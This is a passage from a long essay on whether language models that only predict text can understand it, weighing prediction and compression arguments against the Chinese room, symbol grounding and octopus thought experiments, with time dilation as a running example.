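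In a comment on the post, Gelman's colleague Bob Carpenter replies that Gelman's associations draw on years of logical reasoning, simulation and mathematics. Carpenter cites Herbert Simon's theory that people learn by turning chains of reasoning into quick associations they can use without repeating the steps. This seems right about Gelman, since someone who had never studied statistics could not free-associate usefully in those meetings. But it doesn't show that every system with useful associations must have acquired them by reasoning.

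Gelman's objection does show that fluent text doesn't require understanding at every word. But a good predictor also has to predict what he says after he has stopped to think, so the argument has to rely on a minority of tokens. *BOW* (2025), which presents a method for training language models to reason about the next word, makes roughly this distinction between words that need reasoning and words that don't. After "my mom gave me a pair", the word "of" needs only grammar. If the text goes on to say that the writer kept warm in winter by putting on a pair of something, predicting "socks" is supposed to need reasoning. But a system might predict "socks" by association, because the word appears earlier in the passage and often follows "a pair of".

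### The best possible predictor

Suppose that 95 per cent of physicists who calculate the time-dilation factor for 0.28*c* write 1.042 and the rest make a mistake. The best possible predictor matches the real frequencies, so it gives 1.042 a probability of 0.95, and it gives the right factor for every other speed the same probability. Its predictions must therefore vary with speed exactly as the time-dilation formula does.

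The second premise is true by definition, but it concerns only the predictions. The best possible predictor must give the same results as the physicists' reasoning, and it can reach them by different steps. Block's table, filled with suitable probabilities, would meet this condition. The premise therefore doesn't imply that the professor's silent thoughts have a counterpart inside the system.

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Someone can easily multiply two large prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a system has to factor the product, and widely used encryption has long relied on how hard that is. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make. A student who forgets to take the square root will write 1.085 instead of 1.042, and a system has to know both the correct method and what this student tends to forget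 to predict that error.

Predicting text well can also take less understanding. If a paper's introduction already gives the factor, the system can copy it into the conclusion. Suppose the detective novel has six suspects. A system with no information about them gives each a probability of 1/6, for a surprisal of 1.79 nats. A system that uses only the genre's conventions, that the culprit is rarely the first person the police arrest and rarely anyone who dies halfway through, might narrow the list to three, for a surprisal of 1.10. A close reader who gives the culprit a probability of 0.95 has a surprisal of 0.05. Knowledge of the genre removes a good part of the surprisal, and only the rest depends on following the plot. By Sutskever's own standard, a really good system might narrow the choice to two or three names.

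The primes also show that no real model will be the best possible predictor of all text. A transformer passes its vectors through a fixed number of blocks before giving probabilities for the next token, while the professor could think for as long as he liked. The model can predict his working one step at a time if he wrote it out, but if he wrote only the answer, it has to fit the whole calculation into a single pass. The argument therefore needs the third premise, that real models get close enough to the best possible predictor where it matters.

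### How close training gets

Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as models and their training data grow. Williamson gives the usual formula:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *L* is the loss after training, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to measurements. *L*∞ is the loss of the best possible predictor. It is above zero because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. If α were 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten would halve the second term. With enough parameters and data, the loss gets arbitrarily close to *L*∞.

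That seems to support the third premise, but the formula describes averages and does not show which tokens a model has learned to predict. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the writer Gwern Branwen describes what a model probably learns as its loss falls. The figures are his rough estimates, in bits.

| What the model has learned | Bits per character | Nats per character |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 5.5 |
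| Frequencies of letters and spaces | about 5 | about 3.5 |
| Words and punctuation | 3–4 | 2.1–2.8 |
| Which words occur together | under 3 | under 2.1 |
| Sentences that start to make sense | about 2 | about 1.4 |
| Text that sounds human for a few sentences | 1–2 | 0.7–1.4 |
| (A person, for comparison) | about 0.7 | about 0.5 |

Most of a model's improvement in prediction comes before the text it generates makes any sense. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that guesses the pronoun does worse than one that always gets it right, but by less than 0.02 bits per character. He estimates that a model loses less than a ten-thousandth of a bit if it has a living character turn up dead ten sentences later without explanation. He concludes that "the last bits are deepest", meaning that once a model has learned everything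 easy, it can improve only by learning about causes, motives and logic.

But some of what remains is shallow. A model can always lower its loss a little by learning more facts about names, spelling and the habits of particular writers. Branwen asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicts every string as well as a person does. Predicting every string that well is harder than beating people on average, which Shlegeris and colleagues found small models already do. A model can beat people on average and still be much worse than a physicist at predicting the tokens that depend on physics.

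A calculation shows how little those tokens count. Take a passage of 1,000 tokens in which exactly one, the time-dilation factor, depends on a physics calculation. A model that can't do the calculation gives the right token a probability of 0.05, and one that can gives it 0.95. The saving in surprisal is

−ln 0.05 − (−ln 0.95) = 3.00 − 0.05, or 2.94 nats before rounding.

Averaged over the passage, that is 0.003 nats per token, enough to lower a loss of 1.500 to 1.497. The model could have lowered its loss just as much by raising the probability of each of the 1,000 tokens by 0.3 per cent, for instance from 0.400 to 0.401. When Liu and colleagues added counts of word sequences to Llama 2's predictions, the loss fell by about 0.1 nats per token, more than thirty times as much.

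A single passage, then, puts only weak pressure on the model to learn physics. The adjustment at an individual token can still be large. Training adjusts the score of the correct token in proportion to one minus its probability, so the adjustment is 19 times as large at a probability of 0.05 as at 0.95. But the training program averages these adjustments over a large batch of text, most of which is about other things.

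The same formula recurs across a vast body of text. Suppose that one passage in a million contains a token that depends on time dilation. Llama 3.1's 15 trillion training tokens amount to 15 billion passages, so 15,000 of them would contain such a token, and predicting all those tokens well would save about 44,000 nats. That is negligible compared with the total surprisal of over 20 trillion nats, but training repeatedly makes small adjustments that lower the loss, however large the total is. Adjustments for unrelated facts tend to change the parameters in unrelated ways, whereas adjustments for 15,000 tokens that follow one formula all move the model closer to that formula. They can therefore add up, provided that adjustments for the rest of the text don't outweigh them.

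This makes it possible for a model to learn the formula but does not guarantee that it will. Branwen lists several ways it could fail: there might not be enough text in the world to teach the subtler things, the models might be too small, or they might go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. He writes that he had always found the argument logically impeccable but unconvincing, a bit like a magic trick, until GPT-3 showed how much a model could learn from prediction alone.

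Sutskever has also become more cautious. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he still describes training text as the world "as projected by people onto text", but he says that the supply of text is finite and that he doesn't believe a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He also says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that when a model makes a mistake, it is hard to tell whether the training text happened to give it too little support on that point. If too little support does cause such mistakes, premise 3 may hold for much-discussed parts of physics and fail for neglected ones, even in the same model.

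Post-training can also hide how well a model predicts. The online resource for Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives the example of a dirty joke that would most likely end in a swear word. ChatGPT may be able to predict the word, but its post-training leads it to write a different punchline.

### When a law is cheaper than a list

Restating the argument in terms of compression explains more precisely when a model would learn the formula. Any predictor can be used to compress text by giving short codes to probable tokens and long codes to improbable ones. A token with probability *p* needs about −log₂ *p* bits, so the time-dilation factor takes 4.3 bits if the model gives it a probability of 0.05, but less than 0.1 bits if the probability is 0.95. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

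Suppose someone wants to record the time-dilation factor for every speed from 0.001*c* to 0.999*c* in steps of 0.001*c*. At four digits each, a factor takes about 13.3 bits, so the list of 999 factors takes about 13,300 bits. A formula of 30 characters takes 240 bits at 8 bits per character. A list of the first 18 factors is slightly shorter than the formula, but a list of 19 or more is longer, and the formula stays the same length however many factors are needed. The formula also gives the factor for speeds that aren't on the list, such as 0.2837*c*.

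For a neural network, the break-even point is probably much higher. The 30 characters are enough only for a reader who already knows what a square root is, and a network has to learn that from scratch. Branwen guesses that a network could memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method for addition would take. If time dilation is similar, 15,000 examples might not be enough on their own to reach the break-even point. But a network can use square roots and division in many other subjects, from geometry to finance, so learning this one formula may take little extra space.

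Several things make it more likely that a network will find the law.

- The examples have to vary. A thousand textbooks that all use 0.6*c* can be handled with a single stored answer, 1.25.
- There have to be more of them than the network can cheaply memorise. Branwen calls neural networks "lazy", because they learn superficial regularities and memorised fragments first.
- The network needs enough parameters and enough training to get past that stage.
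- Small adjustments have to be able to lead there. Training can miss a short formula if no half-learned version of it improves the predictions.

A network's size stays fixed during training, so training does not directly reward it for having a short description. The pressure towards one comes mainly from new text. If passages seldom repeat, the next one is likely to contain a speed the model hasn't seen, and a memorised list won't help with it.

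Networks do sometimes find a law under such conditions. Williamson mentions a small transformer that learned a general method for adding numbers that wrap around to 0 at 113. It used the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into waves. The compression argument predicts that a network will find a general method, but this is hardly the one a person would use for addition. The task was also far simpler and more uniform than web text, so the result shows that training can find a law, but not how often it does so in a large language model.

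### From computation to understanding

If a model has learned the time-dilation formula and uses it to predict text, whether it understands anything still depends on the fourth premise. In *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024), Hinton defends that premise by contrasting language models with old autocomplete, which predicted "chips" after "fish and" because the three words often occur together. A language model turns each word into a set of features, lets the features interact, and uses the result to predict the features of the next word. "Lion" and "tiger", for example, share features such as being large and carnivorous. Hinton says this process "is understanding", and he thinks people understand language in much the same way.

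This reply proves too much. In 1985, Hinton built a language model that worked on broadly the same principle, with about 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. If interacting features are enough for understanding, that tiny model understood its words too, and how well current models predict no longer matters. Hinton could answer that understanding comes in degrees and that better prediction requires more of it. But he would then need a separate argument that prediction measures the degree of understanding people have in mind when they ask whether a model understands relativity. Sutskever was careful on this point in 2022, when he called understanding "a bit of a nebulous concept" and said that prediction has the advantage of being easy to measure.

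The mathematician Gregory Chaitin goes further and defines comprehension as compression. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, give a counterexample. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed the observations by copying them in shorthand, but would have understood the planets no better. Similarly, a system can greatly reduce its surprisal on physics texts by learning that "speed of" often precedes "light", but this kind of compression is closer to shorthand than to Kepler's laws.

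On this account, to understand a subject is to have a mental model of how its parts depend on each other. Such a model lets you predict parts of the subject from others, so you don't need to store them separately. Compression therefore follows from understanding but isn't the same thing. On this view, good compression is evidence of understanding, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the system compressed and how. A system that only stores the time-dilation formula has captured one dependence. Someone who understands the theory also sees that the formula follows from the constant speed of light, and that it would be different if light gained speed from a moving clock.

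Queloz and Beckmann also think that people prefer short, simple principles partly because they have to show others what they understand and pass it on. A model trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do this, so they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to read. The network that adds using waves is a small example. If they are right, a model could understand relativity even if nobody can find the textbook formula in it.

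Critics often say that a language model can't understand because it only predicts the next token. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that they confuse what a process selects for with what the resulting system does. Evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing algebra is thinking about algebra, not reproduction. Alexander also favours a theory that the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input, and nobody concludes from this that people don't think.

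His example from a language model is a study of how Claude predicts the end of a line in text of a fixed width. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position on a spiral curve in six dimensions, and compares it with the line's width by, in effect, rotating the curve. The model does this instead of relying on a simple count of how often a line ends after a given word. It was trained to predict the next token, but "predicting the next token" doesn't describe this mechanism.

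Alexander's point rebuts the critics' inference from the training goal to a lack of understanding, but it also weakens Hinton's argument. If we can't infer the mechanism from the goal, we can't infer understanding from it either. Alexander thinks the mechanism is probably a model of the world, much like a person's, but the spiral doesn't show this, because keeping track of a line's length requires no knowledge of what the line is about. To find out whether Llama has learned time dilation or a collection of shortcuts, we have to test it on unusual speeds or examine its internal workings.

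### Which standards the argument reaches

The argument fails if continuing the phrase well only means continuing it fluently, because counting words is enough for that. Gelman's example of meetings suggests that even people produce a good deal of fluent speech with little thought.

A system can match usage after a common phrase by counting which words follow it. To match usage perfectly in all text, it would also have to predict the professor's answer, the geometer's symbol and the factor for 0.2837*c*, because people write those things. It would therefore have to answer new questions correctly, at least wherever people do. Real models match usage only approximately, and the loss calculation shows that they can come very close on average while getting all the physics wrong.

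A system can also write a true paragraph without understanding it by adapting an existing one, so the argument becomes stronger only as the request becomes more unusual. One exchange that impressed Hinton is a borderline case. Rothman reports that Hinton wrote "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It explained that the sentence implied fake news, and when Hinton pointed out the space before "moron", it added that the channel was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. The first explanation describes a familiar kind of joke. The second is less likely to have been in the training text, but ChatGPT gave it only after a hint.

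The argument is strongest when the questions are new and too varied for a single programmed formula to answer. A system of realistic size can't have stored all the answers, so it needs some way to work out what the two postulates imply.

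## The argument that text alone cannot supply meaning

A system might work out that a clock moving at 0.28*c* runs slow by a factor of 1.042 without knowing what a clock is. Some philosophers and linguists think that any system that has only processed text is in this position. They usually argue for this with one of three thought experiments: a man in a room full of Chinese writing, a dictionary in an unknown language, or an octopus. People often cite the three together, but the arguments differ on what is missing, whether a camera would help, and whether a system without it could still hold a conversation.

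### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. One program of the time, from Roger Schank's group at Yale, answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story never mentions whether he ate the hamburger, but programs of this kind could answer that he didn't, because they contained information about how restaurant visits usually go.

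Searle imagined doing the program's job himself in Chinese, which he couldn't read. He sits in a locked room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to which others, based only on their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch of symbols "a story," another "questions," and the symbols he hands back "answers." He gets so good at following the rules that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

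His argument has three premises:

1. A person who knows no Chinese can run any program for answering Chinese questions by following its rules.
2. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that this person lacks.
3. The person doesn't understand the Chinese.

Running a program therefore isn't enough for understanding. Searle accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English better than French and French better than German. But he says that he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and that the computer doesn't either.

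Now suppose the questions are about relativity and the person in the room is a physicist who can't read Chinese. She hands out a correct account of time dilation. She understands the theory but not the phrase or anything else on the paper.

The usual objection is the systems reply, which denies the second premise. It holds that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then have no part outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

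Searle's answer assumes that if the man doesn't understand, nothing inside him does, which isn't obvious. A laptop can imitate an old games console, and the imitated console can crash while the laptop keeps working, so a process inside the laptop can be in a state that the laptop isn't in. Searle rejects the idea of a separate Chinese subsystem because it has only rules for which squiggles follow which, whereas the part of the man that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Searle also complains that his critics simply assume that the system understands. That is fair, because the console example shows only that the system might understand when the man doesn't.

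The size of the job also makes intuitions about the man less reliable, because nobody has a clear sense of what would be true of a process that large. A model with 405 billion parameters does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need about 26,000 years to produce the token after "The theory of special relativity is".

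Searle's argument applies to more than text. Some of his critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a television camera and arms. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that he could match those to other symbols without knowing where they came from. He gave a similar answer about a program that simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker. He thinks machines can understand, because brains are machines, but that brains do so through their biology, much as plants photosynthesise through their chemistry. He doesn't identify which property of brains produces understanding.

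Searle assumes that the program answers perfectly. If he is right, a system can continue any text well without understanding anything, which was also the conclusion from Block's lookup table. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a language model to make a mistake about relativity.

### A dictionary in an unknown language

The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepts Searle's point about symbols but thinks the right connection to the world could solve the problem. He asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more unknown symbols, without end. Harnad thinks learning Chinese this way would be difficult as a second language and impossible as a first. Codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts, but they already have a language and know what people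 tend to write about. He adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. Giving a learner all that text is close to how developers train language models today.

Harnad's solution starts with perception. Someone who sees many horses learns which features separate them from donkeys, and uses the name "horse" for whatever has those features. They learn "stripes" the same way. If they are then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, they can recognise the first one they meet, so the new word gets its grounding from the old ones. Harnad thinks that all the other words of a language can be grounded like this, once a basic set has been grounded in perception.

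He proposed using neural networks to learn the features, and language models are neural networks. But his network would receive images, whereas a text-only model receives tokens. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that an analogous problem therefore arises for models trained only on text. This is sometimes called the vector grounding problem. The vector for "clock" is related in many ways to the vectors for "tick" and "hour", but it isn't clear what relates it to clocks. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) concludes that the models do ground their words and really understand language.

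Harnad wrote that grounding is a problem for explaining the human mind and not for AI in general, a limit that his later readers often miss. If ungrounded symbols are enough for a useful machine, there is no reason to demand that they mean anything to it. But he expected ungrounded programs to keep making absurd mistakes, such as losing track of whether a telephone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he concedes that ChatGPT does much better than anyone would have expected of a system without direct sensory grounding. He attributes this to regularities in language that appear only in very large amounts of text, but still thinks that ChatGPT lacks the connection between its words and what they refer to.

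### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue specifically about language models, by which they mean any system trained only to predict strings. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent that someone can use *e* to express. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*.

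One expression can go with several intents. "The theory of special relativity is wrong" may be a sincere claim on a website that rejects relativity, or a teacher's invitation to find the flaw. Bender and Koller distinguish such intents from conventional meaning, which stays the same across uses, but they think that both connect language to something outside it. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
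2. Text contains only form.
3. A system can't learn this relation from data that contains only one side of it.

So a model trained only on text can't learn meaning.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it predicts B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

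The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept that, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, and would fail the Turing test if A survived.

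| | What is missing | Would a camera help? | Could a system converse perfectly without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Whatever lets a brain understand | No | Yes |
| Dictionary | A link from basic words to things perceived | Yes, with a network that learns categories | Perhaps |
| Octopus | Evidence of what speakers are talking about | Yes, if the images come with the text | No |

Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German, and infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person in the room but not from television or radio. Children seem to need someone who attends to the same thing they do. But television has pictures, so if these studies count against learning from text, they count against learning from video too. And they don't show what a very different learner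 could do with trillions of words.

### What "stochastic parrot" meant

A year later, in a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means involving chance, as when a system picks tokens according to probabilities, and a parrot repeats words without knowing what they mean. They described a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. They argued that the resulting text has no communicative intent behind it, no model of the world and no model of the reader's mind. In their view, it seems meaningful because readers can't help interpreting it, as A does with the octopus's messages.

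In *Stochastic Parrots*, a post looking back on the phrase, Bender (2026) objects to how people now use it. She has never called "AI" a stochastic parrot, because she rejects "AI" as a description of any technology. The phrase referred to large language models used to produce text. The original paper was written in September and October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, when most large language models were used for other purposes.

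The passage makes several claims, which can be true or false independently. If stitching means recombining word sequences that the model has seen, it is pattern-matching in the narrow sense and doesn't describe current models. The claim that models lack communicative intent is more plausible, at least for a base model, which has no evident purpose in telling anyone about Einstein. The way to find out whether a language model contains a model of the world is to look inside it. The 2021 paper instead argues that there can't be one because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Alexander used his example of evolution and algebra to criticise the same inference from training to mechanism.

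### Traces of the world in text

Bender and Koller's third premise isn't true of relations in general, though it sounds obvious. For example, someone who overhears one end of a phone call can often work out what the person at the other end is saying. Harnad would answer that the eavesdropper, like the codebreaker, already knows the language and the sort of thing people talk about, whereas a language model starts out knowing neither.

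A language model does get vastly more text than the octopus, though, and people write much of that text in response to the world. Bears' behavior, for example, led people to write that a black bear often backs away from someone who shouts. In reply to the octopus argument, *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text "somehow mirror the world", so a model that learns the statistics of words also learns something about what the words describe. The paper concludes that models already understand language in an elementary sense.

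Bender and Koller call the islanders' messages a projection of their intents into linguistic form, and they agree that what the octopus learns reflects those intents. But they deny that it could work back from the messages to the intents, however long it listened. Many projections can reveal more than one, however. A round shadow could come from a ball, a plate or a tin can. Shadows of the same object from every side leave far fewer possibilities, although they never reveal its colour. Similarly, a library that covers clocks fits fewer interpretations than a single sentence about them. The amount of text may therefore matter a good deal, even if text carries no evidence of some facts about the world.

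Harnad's merry-go-round argument shows that a reader who follows definitions never arrives at an object, but the pattern of all the words together may still carry information about the objects. Carrying information doesn't require understanding it. Tree rings record the rainfall of past centuries, though trees don't understand weather. The reply from traces therefore shows that the text may contain the evidence a learner would need, but not that a model trained on the text has used that evidence correctly.

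### Testing the octopus

Bender and Koller predict that a system trained on form will eventually say the wrong thing. This can be tested, and they tried it themselves with GPT-2. They gave it a story in which a man chased by a bear asks a survivalist what to do with his sticks. In one completion, the advice was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over his head, after which his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. They also tried "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 completed with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. Bender and Koller wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

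That prediction failed almost at once. GPT-3, a base model from the same year, could add two-digit numbers after seeing a few examples. Today's chat assistants also give sensible advice about bears, and their answers can account for the species. Park authorities in North America generally recommend fighting back against a black bear but playing dead when a brown bear attacks in defence.

The bear example is a less decisive test than the sum. The octopus had read only the islanders' messages, whereas a model trained on the web has read many safety leaflets about bears, and a chat assistant has also had post-training. A model's success with the bear question therefore doesn't show that Bender and Koller were wrong about the octopus. But they also insist that the amount of text makes no difference, and the success of larger models does count against that claim.

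"Climbing towards NLU" responds to the objection that a huge amount of text might be enough. It argues that because people keep having new things to say, the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This overlooks the possibility that the octopus could learn a general method for working out replies, such as the time-dilation formula.

Someone who still accepts Bender and Koller's conclusion can explain a model's success by saying either that its training contained more than form, which is often true, or that the task never required meaning. Bender and Koller consider the second explanation for machine translation. They write that if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched texts, a surprising consequence might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Using this explanation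 for every success means giving up both the prediction that made their argument different from Searle's and the claim that continuing text well requires understanding.

### Images, code and feedback

Many current systems learn from much more than text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) uses "LLM" sometimes for models that process language alone and sometimes for ones that also handle code, images and commands to other software. Bender and Koller say that a system may learn meaning to the extent that its data represents what speakers intend. They illustrate this with two further thought experiments.

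Bender and Koller describe two tests. In one, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does when it runs, and then has to give a program's output. In the other, a model gets English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests ridiculous because the training leaves out what the model would need. Developers now supply this by training models on captioned pictures and rewarding them for programs that give the right output. They also reward responses that people prefer, and a person's preference is indirect evidence of what that person wanted.

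Even plain text contains some evidence of meaning. Colleagues pointed out to Bender and Koller that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks that state what a program should return for a given input. They reply that a learner could use the tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. But a model trained to predict text has to predict the expected output in a unit test like any other text, and running the program, or something equivalent, would help. Worked exercises in a physics textbook play the same role for relativity, because they give a speed and, a few lines later, the corresponding Lorentz factor.

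None of this would impress Searle, for whom images are more symbols. And it doesn't help a base model trained on nothing but text.

### LeCun's case for learning from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks that adding images to a language model isn't enough either. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses what he would do instead. LeCun has spent many years trying to train systems to predict video, hoping they would learn that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently. Prediction worked much better on text, because a vocabulary is finite and a model can give every possible next word a probability. Nobody can do that for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks that cutting the frames into small squares and treating them as tokens doesn't work very well, because most of the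 detail is unpredictable.

He wants systems to learn an abstract description of a scene that leaves out what nobody could predict, then make predictions using that description. Physicists do the same when they relate the pressure of a gas to its temperature and ignore the individual molecules. The result should be what he calls a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. Infants build one by experiment. At about eight months they repeatedly throw toys off their highchairs and watch them fall, and a helium balloon then fascinates them because it doesn't fall.

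LeCun's complaint is more about ability than meaning. He says that a system trained on text and expert answers can seem very clever until someone asks a version of a question that its training didn't cover, and then it looks "totally stupid". The results on rare ciphers showed a similar pattern, but they improved a great deal once models learned to reason at length. His case is stronger for robots and everyday physical sense than for relativity, because time dilation is too small to notice in daily life. A clock on a train travelling at 300 kilometres an hour loses about 1.2 millionths of a second in a year. Watching trains and balls also teaches people that speeds simply add up, which special relativity denies.

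### Borrowed grounding

Perhaps a model doesn't need its own contact with the world if it can rely on other people's. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it, because they use text whose words already have meaning for people. They compare two ways to answer a question. A person can consult written sources and interpret them, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. Either way the person ends up with a set of propositions about the world. The model's answer is sound if

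*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*).

Here *h* is the person's situation, including the question. *P*_AI(*h*) is the set of propositions that the person takes from the model's output, and *P*_human(*h*) is the set that an idealised person could draw from reliable sources. Suppose the question is about a clock moving at 0.28*c*. If the model answers 1.042, that answer is in both sets. If it answers 1.25, that answer is only in *P*_AI(*h*), so it is a hallucination on this definition.

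The formula specifies when a model is reliable, but it can't show that the model lacks understanding. Floridi and his co-authors include an arrow for direct experience of the world only on the human side, and they leave it to the user to give the model's output a meaning. Anyone who thinks that models have some grasp of meaning will reject that set-up. The model's side of it also describes how most people know about relativity, since they have never measured a moving clock and consult sources written by people who have. Someone who learned the theory from a book has circumvented the grounding problem for "time dilation" in much the same way. Unlike the model, though, the reader has experience of what the ordinary words in the book describe.

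The writer Helen Keller is a popular example of how much meaning a person can borrow from other people's words. She lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, but later took a degree and wrote about landscapes and colours she knew from descriptions. Critics in her lifetime accused her of using words that could mean nothing to her. Defenders of language models argue that if Keller understood "blue" from descriptions, a model might understand "clock" the same way.

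But Keller didn't start from descriptions. In her autobiography she recalls how her teacher, Anne Sullivan, held one of her hands under the spout of a pump and spelled "water" into the other. Keller learned the word while someone drew her attention to the thing, which fits the accounts of Harnad and of Bender and Koller. She also remembered a scrap of the word from before her illness. Once she had "water", "cold" and a few hundred other words from touch, taste and smell, "blue" could get at least part of its meaning from them. Her life is good evidence that a person can acquire the basic set of grounded words without sight or hearing. A text-only model has no such set, and there is no human case to compare it with, because no one without any senses has learned a language.

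### What grounds "special relativity"

Nobody can point to a theory, so "special relativity" can't be grounded the way "horse" is. On Harnad's account, it has to inherit its grounding from the words that explain it, and those words lead fairly quickly to clocks, rulers and flashes of light. A blind physicist is at no disadvantage here, since the theory depends on the speed of light and not on how light looks.

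Physicists can also connect the theory to measurements. Muons are unstable particles that form when cosmic rays strike the upper atmosphere, some 15 kilometres up. They last 2.2 millionths of a second on average, so without time dilation they would travel about 660 metres at 0.999*c*. Many reach the ground because time dilation at that speed multiplies the average distance by about 22, to nearly 15 kilometres. Someone who has counted muons with a detector has checked the formula against something that isn't text. But most physicists haven't done this experiment, and those who have done it saw numbers on a screen, which meant something to them because they had already learned the theory.

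Mathematics also helps give the word its meaning, and a text-only system may have access to some of that support. A list of three words contains three things, so text supplies real examples of number, order and repetition. Bender and Koller acknowledge that people can talk about abstract worlds, including arithmetic. A system that could work out 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²) for any *v* could reasonably be said to know what that expression means as mathematics. The expression becomes physics only when *v* is a speed and the result describes what clocks do, which raises the question of grounding again.

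A layperson's understanding of the theory rests on much less. A newspaper editor who has never derived or measured anything learned the term "special relativity" from books and conversation, as a language model does. But the editor has also spent a lifetime looking at clocks and sitting on trains. If grounding is what separates the editor from the model, they differ in their understanding of "clock" and "moving", and hardly at all in their understanding of "relativity".

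A text-only model couldn't pick out a clock from the objects on a shelf, just as the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut. But continuing a sentence about relativity is a different task.

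## What the phrase means on rival theories of meaning

A system that can't pick out a clock may still mean something by "special relativity", depending on how we define meaning. Bender and Koller defined it as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend. Philosophers have proposed several other definitions, some of which a text predictor could satisfy more easily. Language-processing researchers were split in a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, with about half agreeing that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

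### Referring by relying on others

People often use words for things they couldn't describe. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the example in 1975 of someone who knows that elms and beeches are trees but can't tell them apart. If this person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false. But it is false only if their word "beech" refers to beeches, and nothing they know about beeches distinguishes them from elms. Putnam explained this by arguing that ordinary speakers use "beech" for whatever tree experts use it for.

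In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who has arthritis in several joints and comes to think it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, because arthritis is a disease of the joints. The man accepts the correction rather than replying that he was using "arthritis" in his own sense, so it seems he had a false belief about arthritis all along. Burge adds that if doctors had also used the word for pains in the thigh, the same man with the same aches would have believed something true.

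A newspaper editor might think that special relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which is actually general relativity. If a physicist pointed this out, the editor would print a correction. On Putnam's and Burge's view, the editor's phrase therefore refers to special relativity, however little the editor knows about it.

Philosophers call this view externalism because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. One such fact is a word's history. Saul Kripke suggested that someone first gives a thing its name and other people then pick up the name from each other. Cappelen and Dever (2021) point out in *Making AI Intelligible* that we can't find out what "Paris" is about by examining only the person who says "John is in Paris".

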